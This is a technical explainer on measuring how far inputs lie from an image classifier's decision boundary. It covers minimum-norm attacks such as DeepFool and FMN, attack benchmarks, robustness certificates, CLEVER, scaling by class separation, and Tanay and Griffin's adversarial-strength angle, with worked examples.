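1. At the current point, compute the predicted class's lead over each rival and the gradient of that lead.
2. Use these as the score and weights of a linear classifier, and find the nearest rival with the exact formula.
3. Move to where the linear approximation puts the boundary with that rival.
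4. If the network's answer hasn't changed, return to step 1 from the new point.
5. Add up the steps and multiply the total by 1.02, because the procedure often stops on the boundary itself instead of crossing it.

At (1, 0) the score uv − 1 is −1. Its gradient is (v, u) = (0, 1), so the linear approximation puts the boundary 1 unit straight up. The step ends at (1, 1), which happens to lie on the curve, and the extra 2% moves the point across. DeepFool's distance is therefore 1.02, about a quarter more than the true 0.82.

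The error arises because the procedure stops at the first crossing without searching the boundary for a closer one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that their method is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation. It was still an advance in 2015. On the small MNIST network, its perturbations averaged a fifth of the image's length and took 110 milliseconds per image to compute. The optimisation that Szegedy and colleagues had used produced perturbations averaging a quarter of the image's length and took over four seconds per image.

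### A current minimum-norm attack

A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, whereas a fixed-budget attack searches for any perturbation within a given ε that does so. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN). Unlike DeepFool, FMN keeps searching for a smaller perturbation after it crosses the boundary. Researchers were still combining it with other attacks in 2026.

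FMN tracks the correct class's lead over its strongest rival, which is negative when the model is wrong. Each round adjusts a budget ε and then the perturbation:

1. If no attempt has succeeded yet, set ε to the size of the current perturbation plus the lead divided by the size of its gradient. This is the same linear estimate that DeepFool uses.
2. If the model currently misclassifies the point, shrink ε by a small fraction γ, or to the size of the best example so far if that is smaller. If an earlier point succeeded but the current one doesn't, enlarge ε by γ.
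3. Move the perturbation a distance α in the direction that reduces the lead fastest.
4. Pull the perturbation back inside the budget, and clip any pixel that has left the valid range.
5. Reduce γ and α gradually over the rounds, and at the end return the smallest perturbation that succeeded.

Suppose FMN has just crossed the curve near (1, 1) with a perturbation of length 1, and γ is 0.05, so the budget drops to 0.95. The gradient here points diagonally, so the next move might add 0.1 to both entries, making the perturbation (0.1, 1.1). Scaling this back to length 0.95 puts the point at about (1.09, 0.95). There uv is 1.03, so the model still outputs B although the perturbation is 5% shorter. Further rounds move the point down the curve towards (1.38, 0.72), where the perturbation and the gradient point in the same direction and no small move along the curve shortens the perturbation.

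A complicated boundary can have many points that are closer to the original input than the boundary around them, and the fast minimum-norm (FMN) attack may settle at one that isn't the closest overall. The usual remedy is to restart the attack from different points. FMN can also start from an existing adversarial example, which is useful for measuring that example's strength. It first runs ten steps of binary search along the straight line between the original and the example, then continues from the closest adversarial point it found. *HO-FMN* (2024) still alternates between updating the budget and the perturbation, but tunes the attack's settings automatically.

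### Comparing attacks with the best known perturbation

Nobody knows the true distance for a large network, so researchers compare attacks with the best result any of them achieved. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine image models, some undefended and some trained to be robust. It allowed each attack 2,000 queries per input, counting both forward passes (to compute scores) and backward passes (to compute gradients). For each input, the smallest perturbation found by any attack became the reference.

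Their score, called optimality, compares areas under a curve. The curve plots the model's accuracy under an attack against the budget, up to the budget ε₀ at which the combined best results bring accuracy to zero. For a model that starts with perfect accuracy, the area is simply the average distance the attack found, with anything above ε₀ counted as ε₀. The score is then

(ε₀ − the attack's area) / (ε₀ − the reference area)

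and for an imperfect model, ε₀ is multiplied by the clean accuracy.

Three circles lie 0.28, 0.56 and 0.84 from the slanted boundary. The reference area is their average, 0.56, and ε₀ is 0.84. An attack that overestimates every distance by 10% finds 0.308, 0.616 and 0.924. The last is capped at ε₀, so the average is 0.588 and the score is 0.252/0.28 = 0.90. An attack that pushes only horizontally finds 1, 2 and 3. These all exceed ε₀, so it scores 0.

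For Euclidean length on CIFAR-10, DDN was the leading attack, at 92.9%. FMN, which extends DDN to other norms, scored 90.8%. DeepFool was among the worst, at 40.6% in one software library and 32.3% in another. Its estimates looked accurate in 2015 because the alternatives were weaker or slower.

No attack was best for every input, so it makes sense to run several and keep the smallest perturbation. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) worked out how to divide a fixed number of queries among the attacks. Their procedure repeatedly gives queries to whichever attack, restart or target class raises the average optimality most per added query. They chose the combinations on 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others. With perturbations measured by Euclidean length, average optimality on those 13 was 98.8% with 4,000 queries per input and 99.6% with 12,000.

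They also compared their combinations with AutoAttack, the standard fixed-budget test. On one ImageNet model with a Euclidean budget of 3, AutoAttack reduced robust accuracy to 20.3%, while the 12,000-query combination reduced it to 15.5%. Under L∞ at the usual budgets, AutoAttack did better by 0.2 percentage points on average. For grading a single example, the combination is more useful because it returns a distance for each input.

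An optimality near 100% means that an attack comes close to the best result in its pool, but the whole pool may still be far from the true distance. If every attack in the pool fails for the same reason, the scores will still be high.

Researchers still use weak attacks where speed matters. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) uses the fast gradient sign method to obtain upper bounds on the distance to the boundary, which are valid but may be loose. In Cinà and colleagues' tests under L∞ on CIFAR-10, the method's optimality was only 62.9%, even with a search for the best ε on each input.

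### Lower bounds from certificates

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to some size changes the model's answer. The simplest kind uses the slope of the scores. If the predicted class leads by 14 and the lead can fall by at most 25 per unit of distance, the boundary is at least 14/25 = 0.56 away. For the slanted line, this is the exact distance, because the slope is the same everywhere.

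When the slope varies, Weng and colleagues use the steepest slope within a ball of radius R around the input. The guaranteed distance is either the lead divided by that slope or R, whichever is smaller. In the curved example, class A leads by 1 at (1, 0), and the steepest slope within R is 1 + R. The guaranteed distance is therefore the smaller of R and 1/(1 + R), which reaches its maximum of 0.62 at R = 0.62. The true distance, 0.82, lies between this value and DeepFool's 1.02.

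Finding the steepest slope of a deep network near an input is intractable in general. Quick upper bounds on it, such as the product of each layer's largest possible stretch, tend to be so high that the guaranteed distance to the decision boundary is tiny.

Randomised smoothing avoids this by certifying a different classifier. It starts from any base classifier f and a noise level σ. The smoothed classifier g answers with the class that f gives most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to every entry of the input. Suppose f returns the top class with probability at least p_A, and every other class with probability at most p_B. Cohen and colleagues prove that g keeps its answer for every perturbation of Euclidean length below

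R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.125 × 2.56 = 0.32.

The proof for two classes finds the base classifier that would make g change its answer under the smallest perturbation, given that f returns the top class for 90% of the noisy copies. This is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the perturbation and lies 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.32, from the input. When the perturbation moves the centre of the noise that far, half of the noisy copies fall on each side of the boundary, and moving it any further changes g's answer. For any other f with the same probabilities, g's answer stays the same for at least that distance. No larger radius can be proved from the probabilities alone, because f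 might be that linear classifier.

For a linear f, smoothing doesn't change the predictions, and the certificate gives the exact distance. The circle 0.56 from the slanted boundary has p_A = Φ(0.56/0.25) = 0.987, and the formula converts this back to 0.56.

For a network, we have to estimate the probabilities by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image and replaced p_A with a cautious estimate, so that each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Sampling also limits the certified radius. Even if the network assigns all 100,000 copies to the same class, the formula certifies a radius of only about 3.8σ, or 0.95 when σ is 0.25.

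### Both bounds must concern the same classifier

The radius of 0.32 applies to g and gives no guarantee about f, whose boundary might be 0.01 from the input. If an attack on f succeeds at 0.1 and a certificate for g reaches 0.32, both can be correct, but they don't give upper and lower bounds on the same distance.

To bracket the distance for g, the attack has to change g's prediction. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) gives the radius as a lower bound on the smoothed classifier's own minimum distance. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) defines an attack on a smoothed classifier as a nearby point where g, not f, predicts a different class. Such an attack is slower because each check of g's prediction requires many noisy copies of the input.

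Smoothing an ordinary network after training produces a certificate for the smoothed model, so it can't be used to grade an example against the original network. The smoothed model will probably also perform poorly, because a network trained only on clean images often misclassifies noisy ones. Unless a certificate for the original network is available, the result to report is an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary, with a description of the search that produced it.

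### CLEVER: an estimate that certifies nothing

Weng and colleagues wanted an estimate for large networks that didn't depend on any attack. Their CLEVER score keeps the slope formula but estimates the steepest slope by sampling. They measure gradients at random points around the input, keep the largest from each batch, and fit an extreme value distribution to those maxima. The upper end of the fitted distribution is their estimate of the steepest slope, and the score is the lead divided by this estimate.

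If the samples miss a steep region, the estimated slope is too low and the score is too high. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that an estimated bound may not hold, and gave a counterexample. Rounding every pixel to one of 255 levels before it enters a fragile network barely changes the network's behaviour, but makes the output flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps between the flat parts. The gradient is zero at randomly sampled points, so CLEVER rates the model as extremely robust.

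CLEVER's theory assumes that the slope is finite, so it doesn't cover jumps. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a steep but finite ramp, narrow enough that random samples would almost never land on it. Numerical rounding can have the same effect when a unit's gradient becomes too small to represent, and the user gets no warning in either case.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) replied that CLEVER was intended for designers who can see the whole model, and who can therefore skip the rounding step when computing gradients, since rounding leaves a pixel almost unchanged. Weng, Zhang and colleagues tested this on an ImageNet network with 100 images, using the runner-up class as the target. The average score was 0.142 for the plain network, 0.102 after reducing the colours to 3 bits, and 0.115 after JPEG compression, so the added steps didn't make the model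 look more robust. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average change of 0.206 on the same images, which is above all three scores, as expected if the scores are below the true distance.

The reply resolves the rounding example if the user knows where the rounding happens. Goodfellow's main objection still stands, because an average CLEVER score below an attack's average distance doesn't prove that the score is a lower bound for any particular image. CLEVER can serve as a rough comparison, but it can't be used as a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary.

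### Choosing a norm and converting between norms

The norm has to be chosen before the search because it determines which perturbation is smallest. The later grading steps use angles between directions, so they need Euclidean (L2) distances. L∞ is better for comparing results with most published robust accuracies on images.

The Euclidean length of a perturbation with n entries is at least the largest single change and at most √n times that change. The same limits relate the Euclidean and L∞ distances to the decision boundary. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 entries, so √n is 55.4 and an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows a Euclidean length of up to 1.74. The usual Euclidean budget for these images is 0.5, less than a third of that.

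A guarantee shrinks when converted from Euclidean to L∞ distance. The Euclidean certificate of 0.32 covers every perturbation that changes each entry by less than 0.32/55.4 = 0.0058, or about 1.5/255. This is less than a fifth of the standard L∞ budget.

Comparing attacks under different norms can mislead if their budgets aren't converted to the same norm. In *Not So Robust After All*, Garaev, Rasheed and Khan (2023) attacked a defended CIFAR-10 network with ε = 0.25 under both the Euclidean and L∞ norms. Accuracy was 82% under the Euclidean attack and 6% under the L∞ attack, and they concluded that L∞ attacks are much harder to resist. But a change of 0.25 to each of 3,072 entries has a Euclidean length of 13.9, so the L∞ attack was allowed perturbations up to 55 times as long. Even their smaller L∞ budget of 0.025 allowed a Euclidean length of 1.39. The difference in accuracy may be due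 more to the sizes of the budgets than to the norms.

Robustness under one norm doesn't reliably carry over to another, even when measured carefully. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models, and the one that came first under L∞ was in the bottom half under the other three norms they tested.

### Signs of a failed measurement

Gradient masking is a common cause of overestimated distances. It occurs when the network's gradients don't help find adversarial examples, although the examples still exist. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) notes that confirming a suspicion of masking usually means designing a new attack for that network, which is slow and often far from obvious. Gradients of exactly zero are an obvious warning sign. When they appear, it helps to attack the raw scores instead of the probabilities, to treat a rounding step as if it left its input unchanged, or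 to use an attack that needs no gradients. Scionis and colleagues' combinations don't help here, because every attack in their pool relies on gradients.

Another check is to remove the size limit. An attack that can change an image by any amount should always find some input that the model labels differently, so a success rate below 100% points to a fault in the attack or its settings. One implementation that Cinà and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 succeeded on only 38% of images.

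The measured distance can also be wrong because of the software. APGD, an attack that AutoAttack includes, had an optimality of 90.9% under L1 (the sum of the absolute changes) in its original code and 26% in another library. That library made five random starts by default instead of one, which used up the queries before the attack could try smaller budgets. On ImageNet, though, the original code did worse, with a Euclidean optimality of 36.2% against 95.9% for a version with a different loss function. Running an attack first on a linear classifier, where the formula gives the correct distance, can expose some of these faults with little computation.

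Too few steps or restarts are easier to detect. If doubling the steps or adding restarts shortens the distance, the search hadn't finished, and the new distance may still be too long. More searching can only lower the upper bound, so a short distance from a quick attack is enough to show that the boundary is close, but a long one needs checking with different attacks and starting points. If the upper bound falls below a certified lower bound, either one of them is wrong or they were computed for different classifiers.

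A usable report of the distance to the decision boundary includes the norm, the attacks used, the number of queries and restarts, and any robustness certificate for the same model. The distance measures only the smallest change that alters the model's prediction, not how much of the surrounding space the model misclassifies. Whether the distance is small depends on how spread out the data is.

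## Scaling the distance by the spread of the data

The distance to the decision boundary means little on its own. When Tanay and Griffin enlarged the MNIST digits, the ε that made a linear classifier misclassify 99% of them rose from 4.6 to 31, but the altered digits looked no more damaged. The classifiers for the two image sizes also had the same error rate, 2.7%, and similar weight vectors.

The larger images have 51 times as many pixels, so the same change to every pixel is √51 ≈ 7.1 times as large in Euclidean distance. A useful scale should cancel this factor. Researchers have compared the distance with the length of the input, with the amount of random noise that changes the model's answer, and with the distance to the nearest data point of another class.

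### The length of the input

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide the length of the smallest perturbation they find for each image by the length of the image, ‖r‖/‖x‖, and average this over the test set. Their results from 2015 differ by a factor of 100 between datasets:

| Network | Data | Average ‖r‖/‖x‖ |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 0.20 |
| Fully connected | MNIST | 0.11 |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.030 |
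| Network in Network | CIFAR-10 | 0.023 |
| CaffeNet | ImageNet | 0.0027 |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 0.0019 |

The ratio stays about the same when a digit is enlarged, because the image's length also grows by a factor of about 7.1. It is also convenient for tracking one network through training. Five extra passes over DeepFool's adversarial examples raised the ratio by about 50% for the MNIST networks. A perturbation a fifth as long as the image is already large for a digit, and when Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues doubled or tripled the perturbations before training on them, the networks ended up less robust. They suspect that the longer perturbations turned some digits into different ones, and show a 1 becoming a 7.

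One weakness of this scale is that an image's length depends on which colour counts as zero. A digit drawn with 100 white pixels on black has length 10. With black and white swapped, 684 pixels are white and the length is 26. If a perturbation of length 1.5 fools a classifier on the original image, the same perturbation with its signs reversed fools a classifier adapted to the swap, but the ratio of perturbation length to image length falls from 0.15 to 0.057. The ratio also ignores the other classes, so it doesn't show whether a perturbation covers most of the distance to one of them.

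### The distance that random noise needs

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) compares the boundary distance with the distance an input must move along a random direction, forwards or backwards, before the model's answer changes. If the boundary is nearly flat, the second distance is about √d times the first, where d is the number of entries in the input. This is because the cosine of the angle between a random direction and the shortest path to the boundary is small. The factor is 28 for MNIST, 55 for CIFAR-10 and roughly 400 for the paper's ImageNet networks.

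Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, had already related the two distances for linear classifiers. Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, extended the analysis to other noise, including sparse and correlated noise.

The 2016 theorem also covers an attacker who can choose the best combination of m random directions. That attacker needs about √(d/m) times the boundary distance, so the factor falls to 10 when m is 1% of d. Fawzi and colleagues tested this prediction on four networks, with 1,000 images each and m ranging from d/100 to d/4. The measured distances averaged 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted ones.

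These measurements support the formula for many directions at once, but a single direction is much less predictable. For a flat boundary in high dimensions, half of all random directions need more than about 1.5√d times the boundary distance, and about 8% need more than 10√d times. The average over directions is infinite, so the median is a better summary. The theorem also requires a flatter boundary as m shrinks. Fawzi and colleagues estimated the curvature from two-dimensional slices and found it low enough for m around a thousandth of d, which is still about 150 directions for ImageNet.

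This scale fails the image-size test because enlarging the digits raises √d from 28 to 200 without changing how they look. More seriously, the ratio hardly depends on the model. It is about √d for two networks with nearly flat boundaries, even if one boundary is ten times closer to the data than the other.

Noise is more useful as a check on the attack. Suppose random directions on a CIFAR-10 image change the model's answer at a median distance of 30. If the boundary is nearly flat, its nearest point should be about 30/(1.5 × 55) ≈ 0.36 away. An attack that gives a distance of 2 has probably missed the nearest part of the boundary.

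### Class separation

Dividing by the class separation compares the size of the perturbation with the distance from the input to a known example of another class. A decision boundary midway between the input and that example gives a ratio of 0.5. A much lower ratio means that the boundary is closer to the input than it had to be to fit the data. Both distances must use the same norm.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured this separation under L∞ for every training image in four datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (only some of ImageNet's classes). The table shows the smallest separation in each training set.

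| Data | Usual budget | Smallest separation | Separation ÷ budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 36 |

Yang and colleagues summarise this as 3 to 7 times the usual budget, which fits the first three datasets but is too low for the last, ImageNet. The ratios also depend on which budget is used. With the 4/255 now common for ImageNet, its ratio would be about 11, and with the 0.3 that many MNIST studies use, the MNIST ratio would be 2.5.

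They prove that data with such gaps allow a classifier to be both accurate and robust. Suppose points of different classes always lie at least 2r apart, and a classifier gives each input the class of the nearest possible data point. A perturbation smaller than r leaves the input less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the predicted class can't change. For CIFAR-10, half the smallest separation is 0.106, or about 27/255, which is more than three times the usual perturbation budget. For SVHN, it is 0.047, or one and a half times the budget.

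Yang and colleagues conclude that robustness doesn't inherently reduce accuracy on such data, and that the trade-off seen in practice comes from the training methods. Their conclusion is sound for the images they measured, but it holds for new images only if the classes are as far apart in the distribution as they are in the sample.

### Why a sample overstates the separation

Adding images to a dataset can reduce the smallest separation between classes but can't increase it, so the smallest separation in a sample is an upper bound on the smallest separation in the distribution. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) reports smallest separations of 0.88 for MNIST and 0.27 for CIFAR-10, measured on 10,000 images from each dataset. Yang and colleagues got 0.737 and 0.212 on the full training sets, which are five or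 six times as large.

With more data, the closest pair of points from different classes gives a better estimate of the distance between the classes, but the estimate improves quickly only when the data have few dimensions. In the drawing of circles and crosses, the classes are 2 apart. The closest pair is 2.4 apart on average with nine random points per class, and 2.04 apart with 99. On a manifold with k dimensions, halving the distance between neighbouring points takes about 2^k times as many points.

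Classes can even overlap completely in the distribution and still look far apart in a sample. In Shi and Ding's example, two Gaussian classes in 361 dimensions have means only 8 apart, and the best boundary runs midway between them. But because of the noise, two random points from different classes are about √(64 + 722) ≈ 28 apart, and in a sample of a few thousand even the closest pair is more than 20 apart. A classifier could therefore in principle resist every perturbation up to half that distance, or 10, on the sampled points. On new data, a budget of 5.7 was enough to make the classifier with the best possible clean accuracy misclassify 95.5% of inputs.

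Human judgments also support this. Half the smallest separation for CIFAR-10 is 27/255, but some images that Bartoldson and colleagues perturbed by at most 8/255 looked to people like another class. The true boundary can be much closer to an image than its nearest neighbour in the dataset suggests, because most images that people would assign to the other class aren't in the dataset.

A single labelling mistake can also reduce the minimum separation to zero. Yang and colleagues had to remove three of SVHN's 73,257 training images, including a duplicated picture with conflicting labels that would have had this effect. Removing it is reasonable, but a scale this sensitive to one mistake isn't suitable for a whole dataset. Someone grading one example can instead use that image's own separation and state how many images they searched.

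*It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of how data affect robustness, notes that there is no standard way to measure separation on a real dataset. One alternative it describes is the optimal transport distance, the least movement needed to turn the points of one class into those of another. This distance uses all the points instead of just the closest pair, and it leads to a lower bound on the error of any classifier under attack. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the bound was below the error of the best defences of the time, so the data alone didn't account for all of that error.

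*ROBY* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) measures how well classes are separated in the network's internal features instead of in pixels. It combines the distance between class centres with the spread of the data around them. This is fast because it doesn't require running an attack. But each network has its own features, so the result isn't a common scale for pixel perturbations.

### Robustness curves

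A robustness curve avoids the need to choose a single budget by plotting, for every ε, the share of the data that the model misclassifies under some perturbation of size up to ε. Two members of Risse's team had introduced it earlier with Barbara Hammer. If the points are evenly spread, the curve for the slanted boundary in the drawing is zero up to 0.28, reaches 50% at 0.56 and 100% at 0.84.

Risse and colleagues compared four defended CIFAR-10 networks under L∞ and showed that their ranking can change with the budget. The network with ordinary adversarial training (training on attacked images) had the lowest error at 1/255, 38%, but the highest at 8/255, 92%. A network trained to minimise a provable bound on its worst-case loss had 43% error at 1/255 and 73% at 8/255. Of 22 papers from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 reported results for only one budget.

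They also prove that the ranking of two classifiers can switch any number of times as the budget grows. For any two lists of budgets with none in common, there are data and two classifiers such that one classifier does better at every budget on the first list and the other does better at every budget on the second. The curves for real networks are estimates, because an attack can miss adversarial examples, which makes the measured error too low.

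Risse and colleagues use the distance between classes to interpret the horizontal axis. They argue that once ε reaches the smallest distance between data points of different classes, an attacker can turn one of those points into the other, so every classifier must give up either accuracy or robustness. In their table, this threshold is 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for a set of German traffic signs. An ε of 0.3, which is plausible for MNIST, would therefore make no sense for the traffic signs.

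The conflict starts at half that distance. A perturbation of that size can move either of two images from different classes to the midpoint between them. A classifier can give the midpoint only one label, so it must fail on one of the two images. On the same sample, this lowers the threshold to about 0.135 for CIFAR-10 and 0.035 for the signs, and the latter is barely above the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.031. At these thresholds, the conflict affects only the closest pair. In Risse and colleagues' CIFAR-10 sample, the largest distance from any image to its nearest neighbour of another class is 0.70, so beyond 0.35 every image conflicts with at least one other.

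### How well separation predicts robustness

Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, changed the distance between classes while keeping the pictures recognisable. They blurred the edges of MNIST digits, which brings the classes closer together, and pushed CIFAR-10's pixel values towards 0 or 1, which moves its classes further apart. They then retrained networks on each version, with and without adversarial training.

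Their measure of inter-class distance is less sensitive to outliers than the minimum distance. For each image, they average the Euclidean distances to the nearest 10% of images from other classes. They then average the lowest 10% of these values within each class, and average the results over the classes.

Moderately strong saturation raised CIFAR-10's robust accuracy at 8/255 from 43.2% to 78.1%, while an ordinary network's clean accuracy fell only from 95.0% to 93.3%. The heaviest blurring lowered MNIST's robust accuracy at 0.3 from 95.1% to 83.1% but hardly changed an ordinary network's clean accuracy. Across the versions, inter-class distance and robust accuracy were strongly and positively correlated.

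But the distance between classes only partly explains robust accuracy. Ding and colleagues made three versions of MNIST, all with an inter-class distance of 7.12. Robust accuracy was 91.3% when they blurred the digits, 94.6% when they reduced the contrast slightly, and 98.6% when they rounded every pixel to black or white and then reduced the contrast more. The error on the blurred digits was about six times that on the rounded ones.

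Separation between classes limits the robust accuracy a classifier can achieve, but a network may fall far short of that limit, as comparing datasets also shows. Ding and colleagues cite adversarially trained networks with 89.3% robust accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.3 and 45.8% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The MNIST budget is 41% of the smallest gap between classes that Yang and colleagues measured for that dataset. The CIFAR-10 budget is only 15% of the corresponding gap, yet the CIFAR-10 network did far worse. Those networks are old, but Bartoldson and colleagues' much stronger 2024 model still reached only 73.71% on CIFAR-10.

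### One image on three scales

Suppose a CIFAR-10 photograph has a Euclidean length of 28 and lies 0.6 from a model's boundary. Its nearest neighbour of another class is 3.61 away, the smallest such distance in Risse and colleagues' sample. The perturbation needed to reach the boundary is then 0.6/28 = 2.1% of the photograph's length and 0.6/3.61 = 17% of the class separation. Random noise would need a length of about 55 × 0.6 = 33 to reach the boundary, which is more than the photograph's own length, so the perturbation is 1.8% of the noise distance.

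Suppose a traffic sign of the same pixel dimensions has length 25 and a boundary distance of 0.4 under its own model. Its nearest neighbour of another class is 0.90 away, again the smallest such distance in the sample.

| Measure | Photograph | Traffic sign | Closer to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw distance | 0.6 | 0.4 | Sign |
| Share of input length | 2.1% | 1.6% | Sign |
| Share of noise distance | 1.8% | 1.8% | Equal |
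| Share of class separation | 17% | 44% | Photograph |

The sign's boundary is close because another sign is close, and a boundary much farther away would be too near that other sign. The photograph's boundary could be three times as far away and still not reach the midpoint between the photograph and its nearest neighbour. The last row is therefore the most informative for judging the model, provided the dataset is large enough for the distance to the nearest neighbour to be meaningful.

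The noise distance depends on the model, so dividing by it can change which of two models ranks higher, even on a single image. Input length and class separation are the same for both models, so dividing by either keeps the ranking on each image but can change the ranking of the models' averages. For example, two images have lengths 10 and 30. Model A's boundary is at distance 1 from both, and model B's is at 0.6 from the first and 1.8 from the second. B has the larger average distance, 1.2 against 1. After each distance is divided by the image's length, A has the larger average, 6.7% against 6%, because the shorter image now counts for more.

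None of these scales shows why a boundary is close. In the drawing, the circle at (−2, 1) is 3 units from the nearest cross. Its distance to the slanted boundary is 0.56/3 = 19% of this class separation, compared with 67% for the vertical boundary. The low figure shows that the slanted boundary is closer than it needs to be, but not that the cause is its tilt away from the direction in which the classes differ. Detecting the tilt requires an angle, which Tanay and Griffin compute from the class means.

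## Adversarial strength as an angle between two boundaries

To measure a boundary's tilt, Tanay and Griffin reflect the mean of one class across the boundary and check where the reflection lands. If it lands on the mean of the other class, the adversarial strength is 0. If the reflection stays close to the first mean because the boundary is right next to that mean, the strength approaches its maximum of π/2 (90 degrees).

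### Projected images, mirror images and mirror classes

Take two classes, I and J, and a linear classifier with a weight vector c of length 1 and an offset c₀. The signed distance from an input x to the boundary is d(x) = c·x + c₀, which is negative on I's side and positive on J's side. Tanay and Griffin define:

- the projected image of x, which is x − d(x)c, the nearest point on the boundary
- the mirror image of x, which is m(x) = x − 2d(x)c, the point equally far away on the other side
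- the mirror class of I, which is the set of mirror images of all its members.

The projected image has a score of zero, so the classifier has no confidence in either class. The mirror image has the original's score with the sign reversed, so the classifier assigns it to the other class with the same confidence it had in the original's class. With mirror images, there is therefore no need to choose how far past the boundary an adversarial example should go.

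For the slanted boundary, c = (0.28, 0.96). The circle at (−2, 1) has a projected image at about (−1.84, 1.54) and a mirror image at about (−1.69, 2.08), well above the line that holds all the data. For the vertical boundary, the same circle's mirror image is at (2, 1), which is a cross.

By their definition, a classifier has no adversarial examples if the mirror class of I is exactly J and the mirror class of J is exactly I. The idea is that an image projected onto the boundary should lie halfway between the classes, so moving it the same distance again should produce a real member of the other class. The vertical boundary meets this condition, as does the classifier in their problem with black and white half-images, because mirroring an image turns a black right half white and leaves the noisy left half unchanged.

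The condition is very strict. Suppose the crosses ran from 0.5 to 3.5 instead of 1 to 3. Every circle would still have a cross as its mirror image, but the crosses at the ends would have mirror images at −0.5 and −3.5, where there are no circles. The vertical boundary would then have adversarial examples affecting the crosses. Tanay and Griffin don't expect real classes to be mirror images, and use the condition mainly to decide where a graded scale should start.

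### The formula and why it gives an angle

Let i and j be the means of the two classes, and let m be the mirror image of i. The strength of the adversarial examples affecting class I is

arctan(‖j − m‖ / ‖i − m‖)

The numerator is the distance between the reflected mean and the other mean, and the denominator is the distance the reflected mean has moved. The ratio ranges from 0 to infinity, and the arctangent converts it to an angle.

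The only boundary that reflects the mean i exactly onto the mean j lies midway between them, perpendicular to the line joining them. This is the boundary of the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each input to the class with the closer mean. If I and J are mirror classes, their means must also be mirror images, so the nearest-centroid classifier is the only linear classifier that can meet the strict condition, and it often fails to.

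For example, put the means at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and let the boundary pass through the origin with its weight vector at 60 degrees to the horizontal, so c = (0.5, 0.87). The first mean has a signed distance of −0.5, and its mirror image is (−0.5, 0.87). The image is 1 away from the first mean and √3 ≈ 1.73 away from the second. The strength is arctan(1.73), or 60 degrees, the same as the angle of the weight vector.

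The two angles agree whenever the boundary passes midway between the means:

1. Reflection across a boundary through the midpoint doesn't change a point's distance from the midpoint. The points i, j and m therefore lie on a circle whose diameter runs from i to j, which makes the angle at m a right angle.
2. The direction from i to j is that of the nearest-centroid classifier's weight vector, and the direction from i to m is that of c. The angle between them at i is the deviation angle, α.
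3. If the means are D apart, the right-angled triangle gives ‖i − m‖ = D cos α and ‖j − m‖ = D sin α. Their ratio is tan α, so the strength is α.

In the drawing, the means are (−2, 1) and (2, 1). The slanted boundary has distances of 1.12 and 3.84. Its strength is 73.7 degrees, while the vertical boundary has a strength of 0.

The angle is closely related to the scaled distances of the previous section. The distance from the class mean to the boundary is half of ‖i − m‖, or (D/2) cos α. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (Tanay and Griffin, 2018) proves that this is also the average distance from the training data to the boundary, if the classes are equally large and misclassified points count as negative distances. The cosine of α is therefore the average distance to the boundary divided by half the distance between the means, which for the slanted boundary is 0.56/2 = 0.28.

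Enlarging the MNIST digits multiplies both distances by the same factor, so α does not change. Swapping black and white does not change α either, because it preserves the distances between images.

Angles are a poor way to compare very strong adversarial examples. Boundaries at 89 and 89.9 degrees have almost the same angle, but the first is ten times as far from the class means. Their cosines, 0.017 and 0.0017, reflect this tenfold difference.

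### Boundaries that are off centre

A boundary closer to one mean gives the two classes different strengths. Put the origin midway between the means, let h be half the distance between them, and let r = c₀/h. The mean i is then h(cos α − r) from the boundary, so ‖i − m‖ = 2h(cos α − r). The law of cosines, applied to the triangle with corners i, j and m, gives ‖j − m‖ = 2h√(sin²α + r²). The strengths are therefore

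class I: arctan(√(sin²α + r²) / (cos α − r))

class J: arctan(√(sin²α + r²) / (cos α + r))

as long as the boundary separates the means, which requires r to lie between −cos α and cos α.

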